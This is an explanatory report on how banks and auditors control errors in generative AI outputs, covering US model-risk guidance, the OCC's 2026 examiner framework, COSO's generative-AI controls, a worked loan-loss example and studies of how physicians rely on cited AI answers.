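If q is 5%, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 5% with one draft and 64% with 20, and it takes 59 drafts to reach 95%. Doing this for 200 loan files would produce 11,800 memos, which would take a person nearly 4,000 hours to check at 20 minutes each. One draft from each of many files is enough to estimate an average error rate, so a bank can reserve repeated runs for its largest or most unusual loans. Setting the software to always pick the most likely token reduces the variation between drafts, but it can also make the software repeat the same mistake consistently.

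Ongoing monitoring checks that a model still works as products, customers and markets change. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. That interval suits a loan-default model that only the bank can change. A vendor may update a language model several times between reviews, and a test of the old version proves little about the new one. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version for a while. Otherwise the bank can keep a set of test files with known answers and run the model on them whenever the vendor announces a change, and also at short intervals to catch unannounced changes.

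SR 11-7 also told banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff reject or change a model's output. If officers used to correct one credit memo in five and now correct one in fifty, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking the memos.

The principle of effective challenge still applies to generative models, but its conditions are harder to meet. Few bank validators have trained a large language model, and none can make the vendor retrain one. They can exert influence by refusing to let the bank use the model, or by limiting it to tasks where someone can check the answer.

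### The revision of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC published the new guidance with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve numbered it SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The agencies narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods and excluded simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it.

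The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance, along with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out actions through other software. The only reason they gave was that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Marlow's repayment ratio therefore falls outside the guidance whether it is calculated in a spreadsheet, which counts as simple arithmetic, or in a language model's memo, which counts as generative AI. The bank's default model is still covered, even if one of its inputs is the $1.4 million that the language model copied from Marlow's application form.

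*Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, complained to the White House before the revision that the 2011 framework was ill-suited to modern AI and slowed its adoption. The exclusion has some merit, because rules that demand outcomes analysis of a memo could produce a lot of paperwork and catch few errors. But the agencies could have kept sensitivity tests, independent challenge and inventories, which also work on language models, and dropped the rest. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the agencies did recognise that a bank's existing risk management should inform its controls for the excluded systems. The commentary in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to resolve many of the questions themselves.

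Unlike US regulators, India's central bank included AI models that generate content in its final guidance on model risk, issued on December 3, 2026, and asked for human oversight and verification of their output. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that where a bank can't inspect a vendor's design or training data, it may test outputs against set benchmarks, compare them with past results and measure how stable they are. SR 11-7 offered largely the same substitutes for closed vendor models in 2011, so secret training data alone was probably not a good enough reason for US regulators to leave generative AI out.

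In April the American agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Such a request seeks public comments and often comes before new guidance. Steptoe's account of the regulatory background, published on November 16, covers the April guidance and a framework that state bank supervisors released in September, but doesn't mention a request. This suggests that the agencies may not have issued one by then.

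### What OCC examiners may ask

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap by issuing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots as well as more powerful systems. The OCC (2026) framework arranges 16 components under six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

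| Pillar | Subject | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Consequences of unfit output or actions | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
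| Resilience | Detecting failures and recovering from them | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The OCC's framework shapes the questions examiners ask but creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points to its permissive wording, such as what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

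An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. Since November 2, 2026, the OCC has needed either an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk to issue one. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) concludes that departing from the framework would not justify one by itself. One invented contract in one memo probably wouldn't either, unless it exposed a wider failure in how the bank lends.

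The OCC accepts that conventional validation may be inadequate when a system's answers vary, when it changes often or when it is built on another company's model. It encourages tests for hallucinations, for hostile inputs and for different behaviour on similar prompts, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists attempts to break the system and grading by a second language model among the methods. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The rare events matter more for a system that writes memos, because a high average score can hide a single omission that would change the decision.

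The OCC is most specific about statements to customers. It names hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies, and suggests that banks limit what a system may state automatically, verify high-impact answers and correct mistakes promptly. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) takes this to mean that the OCC treats such errors as a matter of consumer protection law. The credit memo stays inside the bank, so this part of the framework does not apply to it.

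The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches a running system and can step in. The loan officer who signs Marlow's memo is in the loop. She needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject it, and the OCC warns against reducing her role to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine the review. The OCC prepared the framework itself with AI assistance, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

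**Reversing and reconstructing actions.** According to the National Law Review, the framework's considerations include keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse the harm. Running the model again would not reconstruct the Marlow memo, since the model may write a different one and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. The bank has to save the evidence at the time: the loan file as the model received it, the instructions, the model version, the draft and the officer's changes. With these records it can also find other memos written by the same version. Reversing the harm is harder. The bank can withdraw a memo quickly, but it usually can't demand its $2 million back just because its own memo was wrong.

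The OCC's illustrative system sorts AI uses into four risk tiers based on seven factors: reversibility, decision consequences, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and where the model comes from. In the examples Crowell & Moring reproduce, summarising documents for credit memos is in Tier 3 (moderate risk), with mandatory human approval and reversible results. AI-assisted underwriting is in Tier 2 (high risk), and real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1 (critical).

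The Marlow tool could go in either of the middle tiers because it summarises a loan file but also recommends approval, which is a large part of underwriting. A bank that wants lighter controls will describe it as a summariser. The lower tier is also based on the assumption that human approval catches errors. If officers catch only 30% of them, as in the illustrative figures earlier, the bank has lowered the risk rating because of a control that misses most errors. A bank should measure the catch rate before it relies on the lower tier.

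The OCC's overarching principle has a similar weakness. The principle is that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. That is true of many drafts, but Marlow's memo is also an internal draft, and the bank relies on it to release $2 million.

### Whose risk is a hallucination?

The OCC says AI adds to risks that banks already manage, so examiners should not treat it as a separate risk category. That avoids a new bureaucracy but leaves each bank to decide which risk category a hallucination belongs in. In December 2023, the OCC had warned about AI, including generative AI's "inaccurate responses that appear credible", and named compliance, credit, reputation and operational risk, according to Fox Business' *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*. The National Law Review's list for the new framework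 also includes model risk and third-party risk.

The argument for classifying a generative model's false statements as model risk is that they come from a statistical system, and validators know how to test such systems. India's central bank in effect agrees. The American agencies removed generative AI from their model risk guidance in April, yet the OCC made model risk management one of the 16 components in November and regards some of its principles as instructive. The drawback is that a validator may test only the model and overlook the officer who signs whatever it writes.

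The capital rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, define operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This definition covers a bank officer's errors. A biased model could also count as a failed system if tests show that one figure in a file skews the model's other estimates. But the category is so broad that staff may log a contract invented by a model as a clerical slip, like a mistyped account number. A clerk's slip affects one file, while the same model may be inventing contracts in hundreds of memos.

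Many banks buy their language models from vendors, which exposes them to third-party risk. A vendor can change a model without the bank's agreement, and may itself depend on a model from another company with which the bank has no contract. Greenberg Traurig stresses that the bank is still accountable. The vendor may also not be at fault, since the $1.4 million error is the bank's own if the bank never told the tool to prefer audited accounts to the application form.

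The choice affects who has to act. The arrangements below are typical ones, and neither the April guidance nor the November framework prescribes them.

| Classification | Likely owner | What the bank tests | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk | The unit that uses the model, with independent validators challenging it | The model's output, before use and after changes | A validation finding, perhaps with limits on use |
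| Operational risk | The lending unit, with operational risk staff overseeing it | The whole process, including the officer's review | A loss event or a near miss |
| Third-party risk | The manager of the vendor relationship | The vendor's controls, change notices and contract terms | A vendor incident, perhaps with a claim for damages |

Suppose Marlow, the cardboard-box maker, defaults and the bank loses $800,000. Under model risk, the validators may write a finding that gives no dollar figure. Under third-party risk, the bank may try to recover the money, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, and American Banker cites a report that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps for generative AI. Operational risk has the most developed system for recording losses, but the $800,000 may not appear there either, because the Basel rules generally exclude a loss from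 operational loss data if the bank's capital calculation for credit risk already accounts for it. The bank would then record the loss as an ordinary bad loan.

A bank can make the lending unit responsible for every error in a memo, whatever the cause, and tag each error with the model version, the vendor and the check that failed, without having to choose a single label. This fits the OCC's approach of tracing AI's contribution to existing risks, and it gives validators and vendor managers the same record. The bank also needs to record errors that officers caught before signing, because these cause no losses and so don't appear in loss data. To find errors the officers missed, someone has to check a sample of signed memos against the loan files.

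## The 2026 COSO guidance on internal control over generative AI

The Marlow loan also affects the bank's published accounts. Every quarter the bank estimates its future losses on existing loans, and any increase in the estimate reduces its profit. If a language model helps prepare the estimate, the model's errors can mislead investors as well as loan officers. Companies guard against errors in their accounts through internal control, the procedures that give them reasonable assurance about their operations, reporting and compliance. The best-known American framework for internal control comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission.

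### Why auditors use COSO's framework

COSO is a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. According to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule published in the Federal Register (2003), the Treadway Commission was formed in 1985 to study fraudulent financial reporting. It found several competing ideas of internal control and recommended that its sponsors agree on one. COSO published the result in 1992 as *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* and revised it in 2013.

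The framework became much more important after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting each year. They must use a recognised framework from a body that followed due process, including public comment. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the SEC identified COSO's as the framework of choice. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of public companies, says in its standard for audits of internal control, *AS 2201* (2007), that an auditor should use the same framework as management. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) calls COSO's the most commonly used framework for this purpose.

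The framework has five components. The control environment covers who is responsible for what, and whether those people are honest and competent. In risk assessment, managers work out what could go wrong. Control activities are checks, such as a second person's approval of a payment. Information and communication means getting reliable information to the people who need it, and monitoring means finding out whether the other components still work. COSO divides the components into 17 principles.

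### Outputs as claims

In February 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich et al., 2026), which explains how to apply its internal control framework to generative AI. Three professors, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote it. The guidance starts from the premise that a model can sound confident when it is wrong. Controls should therefore treat the model's outputs as claims that need evidence.

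With ordinary accounting software, an auditor can test a calculation once and then rely on it heavily, provided the company controls changes to the program. For this reason, the PCAOB's standard generally treats automated controls as lower risk. A language model's answers vary, so one good test proves much less. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the Tennessee Society of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, describes this as a shift from asking whether a system works as designed to asking whether its outputs are reliable.

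The guidance has less authority than the framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that it neither updates the 2013 framework nor lists every risk or control. Emett and colleagues are a little inconsistent on this point, since they offer "minimum control expectations" in their summary but describe the examples in their appendix as illustrative. A company could skip one of the controls without having a deficiency, or adopt them all and still have one.

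### Eight capability types

The guidance sorts generative AI into eight capability types, based on what it does, because product names change quickly. The types run roughly from collecting data to making decisions, and errors in an early step can spread to later ones. The table gives a few of the controls and metrics that Emett and colleagues list.

| Capability type | Example of use | Control | Metric |
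|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Reading discount terms in supplier contracts | A person reviews fields with low confidence scores | Accuracy of each field, by document template |
| Transformation | Putting data from several freight carriers into one format | Reconcile the data before and after | Transformation error rate |
| Posting | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Post automatically only above a tested confidence threshold | Share of automatic postings within tolerance |
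| Orchestration | Sending audit papers to suitable reviewers | Simulate routing changes before using them | Rate of overrides and escalations |
| Judgment | Forecasting cash flow | Require citations and test forecasts against outcomes | Forecast error; hallucination rate in a sample |
| Monitoring | Looking for duplicate vendor records | Two people approve changes to the detection rules | Share of alerts that are correct; share of real problems found |
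| Knowledge retrieval | Summarising competitors' product launches | Check that sources are complete and up to date | Share of summaries that need correction |
| Human–AI interaction | Drafting letters to shareholders | Verify text before it enters official records | Share of sessions with citations |

The guidance gives no target values for any of these metrics. A single target would make little sense for both shareholder letters and invoice matching, but without one, a bank that samples its memos and finds a hallucination rate of 3% must decide for itself whether to keep using the tool. Emett and colleagues expect companies to move from pass-or-fail tests towards tolerances for several qualities at once, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage.

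The guidance's examples of failures, all from unnamed companies, are useful because many involve missing information. When a freight carrier changed its data format, fuel surcharges disappeared from another company's cost reports. A marketing team's system kept writing summaries after one of its data sources stopped updating, and left out a major competitor's new product. In a third case, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, and an AI system stopped recording the monthly expense. Checking the sources cited in these outputs would probably have found nothing wrong. The accountants in the third case found the missing expense by comparing the month's figures with what they expected.

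### A loan-loss estimate

The guidance has no example about loan losses, so the bank and figures below are imaginary. The bank has $400 million of loans to small manufacturers, including $2 million to Marlow. A language model reads the loan files and an economic forecast, proposes a loss estimate, writes a memo to justify it and drafts the accounting entry.

The bank uses a simple method: it multiplies the loans by the share it expects to lose each year and by the average number of years they have left. It used to lose 0.4% a year, but the forecast shows unemployment rising, so the right figure is now 0.5%. The loans have four years left on average. Marlow is losing a major customer, so the bank should take its loan out of the group and estimate its loss separately, at $800,000. The correct estimate is

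$398 million × 0.5% × 4 + $0.8 million = $8.76 million.

Under COSO's control environment, the bank names an owner for the tool and a reviewer qualified to judge a loss estimate. Nobody who can edit the tool's instructions should also approve its estimates. A lower loss estimate means higher profit, so a manager whose bonus depends on profit might quietly change the instructions to favor optimistic forecasts.

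For risk assessment, staff work through awkward scenarios, such as a vendor updating the model a week before the end of the quarter. They should also decide whether each step needs generative AI. Emett and colleagues warn against using it where simpler technology would do, such as for multiplying three numbers.

The control activities include a citation for every important claim and a record of any disagreement between reviewers. For information and communication, the memo lists its sources, the model version and the tool's known limitations for the controller (the bank's chief accountant). For monitoring, the bank compares its estimates with the losses that follow.

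KPMG adds that companies should review the process from end to end. The loan-loss tool combines ingestion, retrieval, judgment and posting, and information can get lost between these steps. One step might read "0.5% a year" correctly and pass on only "0.5%".

The amount of evidence the bank needs depends on what the guidance calls AI reliance. If the controller approves the estimate after reading only the model's memo, the bank is relying on AI and has to keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version and enough evidence to show that the control works. If one of her staff recalculates the estimate from the bank's own records, there is no reliance and the bank may need less evidence about the model. In the guidance's example of non-reliance, an employee redoes all or a sample of the matches that an AI system suggests. Sampling works well for thousands of invoices, but the bank makes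 only one loan-loss estimate a quarter, so somebody has to redo the whole calculation.

### Matching errors to controls

Suppose the model makes one of the five errors from the original Marlow memo:

- It invents a government guarantee that covers all losses on $50 million of the loans.
- It cites the economic forecast but misreports it as showing stable unemployment, so it uses 0.4%.
- It leaves out Marlow's departing customer, and Marlow's loan stays in the group.
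- It has all the right figures but forgets to multiply by the four years.
- It multiplies correctly but takes the average life from an old table that says three years.

In the table, "COSO" marks controls adapted from the guidance.

| | Invented guarantee | Misreported forecast | Omitted customer | Missing multiplication | Outdated loan life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | The model adds a sentence typical of such memos | The model takes the wrong figure from the right document | The search misses the note, or the model ignores it | The model combines true figures wrongly | An old table is still in the document store |
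| Detectability | Easy, with one search | Moderate, because someone must read the page | Hard, because nothing in the memo points to it | Easy by recalculation, very hard by lookup | Hard, because the memo matches its source |
| Consequence (losses understated by) | $1.00 million | $1.59 million | $0.76 million | $5.97 million | $1.99 million |
| Preventive control | Require a source for every claim (COSO) | Import the forecast from a data feed | Check that the search covers all required sources (COSO) | Calculate in ordinary software (COSO) | Use only the current loan system (COSO) |
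| Detective control | Search the bank's register of guarantees | Compare the memo with the cited page (COSO) | Compare the memo with a separate list of troubled loans | Recalculate, then vary the inputs (COSO) | Check the date of every input (COSO) |
| Corrective control | Remove the guarantee and search other memos for more | Correct the rate and recheck other figures from the forecast | Add the estimate and repair the search | Correct the total and rerun earlier quarters | Delete the table and rerun estimates that used it |
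| Owner | Head of credit risk | Bank economist | Head of problem loans | Controller | Owner of the loan data |
| Evidence for an auditor | The auditor's own search of the register | The page, with the figure marked | The dated list, matched to the memo | The auditor's own recalculation | A dated extract from the loan system |

No row comes entirely from COSO. The preventive and detective rows combine COSO's controls with additions for this bank, and the other rows apply its approach. The guidance says that every tool needs a named owner but doesn't specify that person's job. It also recommends logging each problem, its root cause, the correction and a follow-up test. Such a log would suit all five corrections.

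### Cause, consequence or detectability

Emett and colleagues use all three ways of sorting errors. They tell companies to choose controls based on the effect of a possible error, how fast harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect, and to trace deficiencies to their root causes. Reviewers with little time still have to decide what to do first.

Sorting by cause doesn't help her much, because she learns the cause only after finding the error. Causes and errors also don't match one to one. The missing multiplication, for example, might come from faulty reasoning, a vendor's update, or a reading step that dropped the words "a year". The cause does matter for the repair, because telling the model to think harder about lifetime losses wouldn't help if those words never reached it.

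Consequence has stronger support from auditing. Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a weakness depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has happened. This makes sense here because the model could invent a $50 million guarantee this quarter and a $200 million one the next. The standard also requires auditors to consider weaknesses in combination. If the auditor regards $1.5 million as material, meaning large enough to influence investors, neither the invented guarantee nor the omitted customer is material alone, but their combined total of $1.76 million is.

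But the reviewer can use the size of a possible error only to decide how thoroughly to check. Knowing that nearly $6 million is at stake, she might spend two more hours opening citations and find that all of them are correct.

It is better to sort errors first by the kind of check that would reveal them. The reviewer then has a list of checks to do: search the register, read the forecast, compare the memo with the list of troubled loans, recalculate the total and check the dates of the inputs. She can then decide how much time to give each check based on the consequences of the errors it would reveal. Sorting errors from easy to hard to detect would be a mistake, because she would probably do the easy lookups and run out of time before reaching the omissions. How detectable an error is also depends on the bank. If it keeps no register of guarantees, an invented guarantee is much harder to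 detect.

Hallucinations and reasoning errors need different controls. Looking up the source usually settles whether a guarantee exists or what a forecast says, but it seldom exposes a reasoning error, such as the one in the credit memo's repayment ratio. In the case of the missing multiplication, the $398 million, the 0.5% and the four years all appear in the bank's records, so checking each figure would not reveal the omission.

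Recalculating the estimate does catch the error, as does the sensitivity analysis that bank validators use. If the reviewer raises the average life from four years to five, a correct estimate rises by $1.99 million, while the faulty one does not change. Comparing the estimate with the previous quarter's would also help. If the bank held the same loans then, its estimate was $400 million × 0.4% × 4, or $6.4 million, and a drop to $2.79 million would look odd when the forecast has just worsened.

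Some reasoning errors involve no formula. The model might conclude from four good years that losses will stay low, although all four came during an economic boom. The guidance recommends comparing forecasts with actual results and with a second model's forecasts. But actual results arrive slowly. If the bank set aside only $1.99 million for the group, about a year of normal losses would use it up, and by then the bank would have published several more quarterly reports.

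### The Journal of Operational Risk pilot

There is little evidence on how much controls of this kind reduce errors. One of the few published figures comes from a pilot in the *Journal of Operational Risk*. Sharma's *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* proposes a six-pillar framework that draws on COSO and NIST, and reports a test on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. In the test, "structured governance" cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%, a fall of 78%. The reported p-value is below 0.001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the governance had no effect.

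The cause of the improvement is less clear. The abstract names two main measures, "continuous supervisory overlays" and "radical prompt auditability". The first appears to mean ongoing checks while the system is in use, and the second keeping the model's instructions open to inspection. The abstract does not report how much each contributed to the fall. A record of prompts cannot by itself stop a model from inventing a guarantee, so someone or something must have changed the instructions or filtered the answers. Filtering can also remove true statements, and the hallucination rate does not measure that loss.

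Sharma used a snapshot of GPT-4 from June 2023, which kept the model from changing during the test but makes the figures a poor guide to current models. A newer model might start well below 14.2%, and its remaining errors might be harder to remove. The sample is also small. The 14.2% cannot be a share of 100 excerpts, so it must be a share of something else, perhaps individual claims or repeated runs. If it is a share of claims, those from the same excerpt may tend to be right or wrong together, which would make the evidence weaker than the number of claims suggests.

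A hallucination rate also does not count omissions or reasoning errors. Sharma tested his own framework on public documents, so a bank would need to repeat the test on its own loan files before relying on the result.

### Paperwork and accuracy

An obvious objection to control lists is that an organization can have all the required paperwork and still make errors. Emett and colleagues suggest keeping documents such as source inventories, prompt libraries, decision memos and sign-off records. The bank could have all of these and still understate its losses by $5.97 million. Goldberg Segalla had a written AI policy when it filed a motion that cited an invented case.

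Many of the guidance's metrics can look good even when outputs are wrong. The share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off can reach 100% if reviewers click without reading, and the citation rate can be perfect when the model cites the right forecast but misreports it. By a rough count, only about seven of the 25 metrics directly measure whether outputs are right. The rest include completed training courses, blocked prompts and the share of rules with a named owner.

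Emett and colleagues say their goal is "traceability, not paperwork", and that the amount of documentation should depend on the risk. Good records are useful once somebody suspects an error, but they do not make anyone look for one. If the bank discovers that the table of loan lives is outdated, it can use the records to find every estimate based on that table.

The stronger reply is that auditors are supposed to test controls as well as read about them. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor tests a control's design by considering whether it would prevent or detect a material misstatement if competent people carried it out as prescribed. She tests its operation by finding out whether competent people do carry it out that way. The standard ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again herself. Asking staff is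 not enough on its own, and a signed review sheet is weaker evidence than performing the control again. KPMG similarly says that companies will need to validate the guidance's confidence scores, dashboards and logs through testing.

Testing answers the objection only if the auditor also evaluates the control's design. Suppose the bank's control is to confirm that every figure in the memo has a source. The auditor repeats the check, finds a source for every figure and concludes that the control operated perfectly. But the estimate still hasn't been multiplied by four, as it should have been. To notice the weakness, she has to consider which of the five errors the control could catch.

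A quarterly control also runs only four times a year, so there are few chances to test it. Even if it works every time, the 95% upper confidence limit for its failure rate is 53%, treating the quarters as independent trials. The bank can get more evidence by planting known errors in practice memos and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find all 20 missing multiplications but only 6 of 20 omissions, the bank needs a better check for omissions, even if reviewers have signed every memo.

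## Physicians who receive AI answers with citations

Medical researchers can use exam questions to measure how many AI errors physicians catch, because they already know the right answers. To measure this for its own reviewers, a bank has to plant errors in practice memos or recheck memos the reviewers have signed. The researchers record a physician's own answer, show her the model's, and see whether she changes hers for better or worse. One recent experiment also put citations beside each AI answer and asked the physicians whether the cited passages supported it. Lawyers and loan officers have to make the same judgment about a brief or a memo.

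### The CORA experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system they had built to answer questions about skin disease. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and a language model answers from the results, as in the research tools sold to lawyers. If the first search finds too little, it can search twice more with a new query.

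The researchers recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology across 21 countries. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. The instructions told her to judge the support separately from whether she believed the answer. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong, and the physicians got no feedback as they worked.

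Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. The table splits the decisions by who was right at the start. Its first and last rows are calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing CORA |
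|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If the physicians had copied its answers, they would have scored about five percentage points higher. They answered correctly in 31 decisions that CORA got wrong, but incorrectly in 67 that it got right. In 61 of those 67, they gave a wrong answer after seeing the right one. In the other six, they abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with. These six may have been slips, or a cited passage may have confused a physician.

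As a detective control, the physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, so c in the earlier formula for remaining errors was 34%. Of the 61 errors they missed, 44 were on questions they had also answered wrong on their own.

The result means that a reviewer can do better with the model than without it and still make the model's output worse. This is a poor argument for removing the physician, because an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while a real patient may have an unrecorded symptom that only a good question will bring out.

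### Two measures of reliance

Average accuracy combines two skills, accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues measure them separately, using definitions from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2023).

Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that physicians adopted when they had been wrong:

110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that physicians resisted when they had been right:

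31 / 48 = 64.6%

Both measures leave out the decisions in which the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on each. A physician who copies every AI answer scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who ignores the AI gets the reverse. A physician who accepted advice at random 70% of the time would score 70% and 30%, and random acceptance at any other rate would also give a total of 100%. The physicians' total was 129%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Pure automation bias would have produced high adoption with almost no resistance.

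The two rates are nearly equal, but the physicians had far more chances to accept good advice than to reject bad advice, so excessive doubt caused more errors on these questions than excessive trust. They failed to use correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times.

Physicians also leave good advice unused when the model outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

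Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American generalist physicians cases of the kind they would normally refer to a specialist. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those using conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate steps that the model had recommended. If they had added all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's. The scoring favours thorough plans, since it often counts a step as missing when the plan only implies it. Even so, the physicians consulted the model only briefly, exchanging an average of 1.8 messages with it per case.

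### When a citation seems to support the answer

The most important result in the CORA experiment appears when the two measures are split by the physician's own rating of the citations.

| Physician's rating of the citations | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

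Physicians who saw no support for a wrong AI answer almost always kept their own right answer. Those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer switched to it in 15 of 23 decisions (65%). When a citation seemed to support right advice, physicians switched to it 77% of the time, only 12 percentage points more often. Accepting advice at random would produce no difference, so physicians could barely tell good advice from bad when a citation seemed to support it.

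A cited passage can be on the right subject without settling the question. Suppose the question is whether a patient has the type of rosacea with lasting redness and visible blood vessels or the type with pimples. A textbook passage on how common rosacea is would concern the right disease but wouldn't help identify the type. The citation for the 6% growth figure in the Marlow memo had the same flaw, because the report was real and dealt with the cardboard market but did not support the figure. Chanda and colleagues suspect that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

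The physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought the citations supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 13 without apparent support and 11 with it. If a hospital sent only the unsupported answers for a second opinion, it would catch just over half the errors.

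The physicians also appear to have been right to defer when they saw support. Among the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with apparent support. Deferring in all 144 would therefore usually have been right, although it would have produced 23 harmful changes. Without apparent support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75, yet the physicians adopted only 17 of those 50 answers. Telling physicians to be more sceptical of AI would therefore probably have lowered their scores. Making citations a better guide to whether the answer is right would be more useful. For example, the system could indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

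### Other explanations for the pattern

The groups are small, at 23 and 25 decisions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If physicians had kept four more of the 23 right answers, resistance to apparently supported errors would have been 52% instead of 35%. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. Because they do not overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

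A more serious problem is that the researchers did not randomly assign how well the citations supported CORA's answers. Each physician rated the citations after choosing an answer and seeing CORA's. A physician who had guessed might read a vague passage generously and then switch to CORA's answer, while one who was sure of her answer might dismiss the same passage. The physician's confidence would then explain both the rating and the decision, and the citation might have had little effect. Physicians' ratings of individual passages agreed only to a low or moderate degree, so confidence could easily have influenced them.

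Random assignment would settle this question. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match their topic or contradict them, or with no passage. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues found that citations increased people's stated trust in an answer even when the citations were randomly selected. The participants were not experts, however, and trusting an answer is different from changing a diagnosis because of it.

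The CORA experiment also had no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI. People sometimes correct themselves when they reread a question, so part of the improvement might have nothing to do with CORA. The table gives a reason to doubt that this part is large, since all 110 corrections came when CORA's answer was right. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician reached the right answer on the second attempt. This evidence is imperfect, because those questions were probably harder than average and seeing a wrong answer with sources may discourage further thought.

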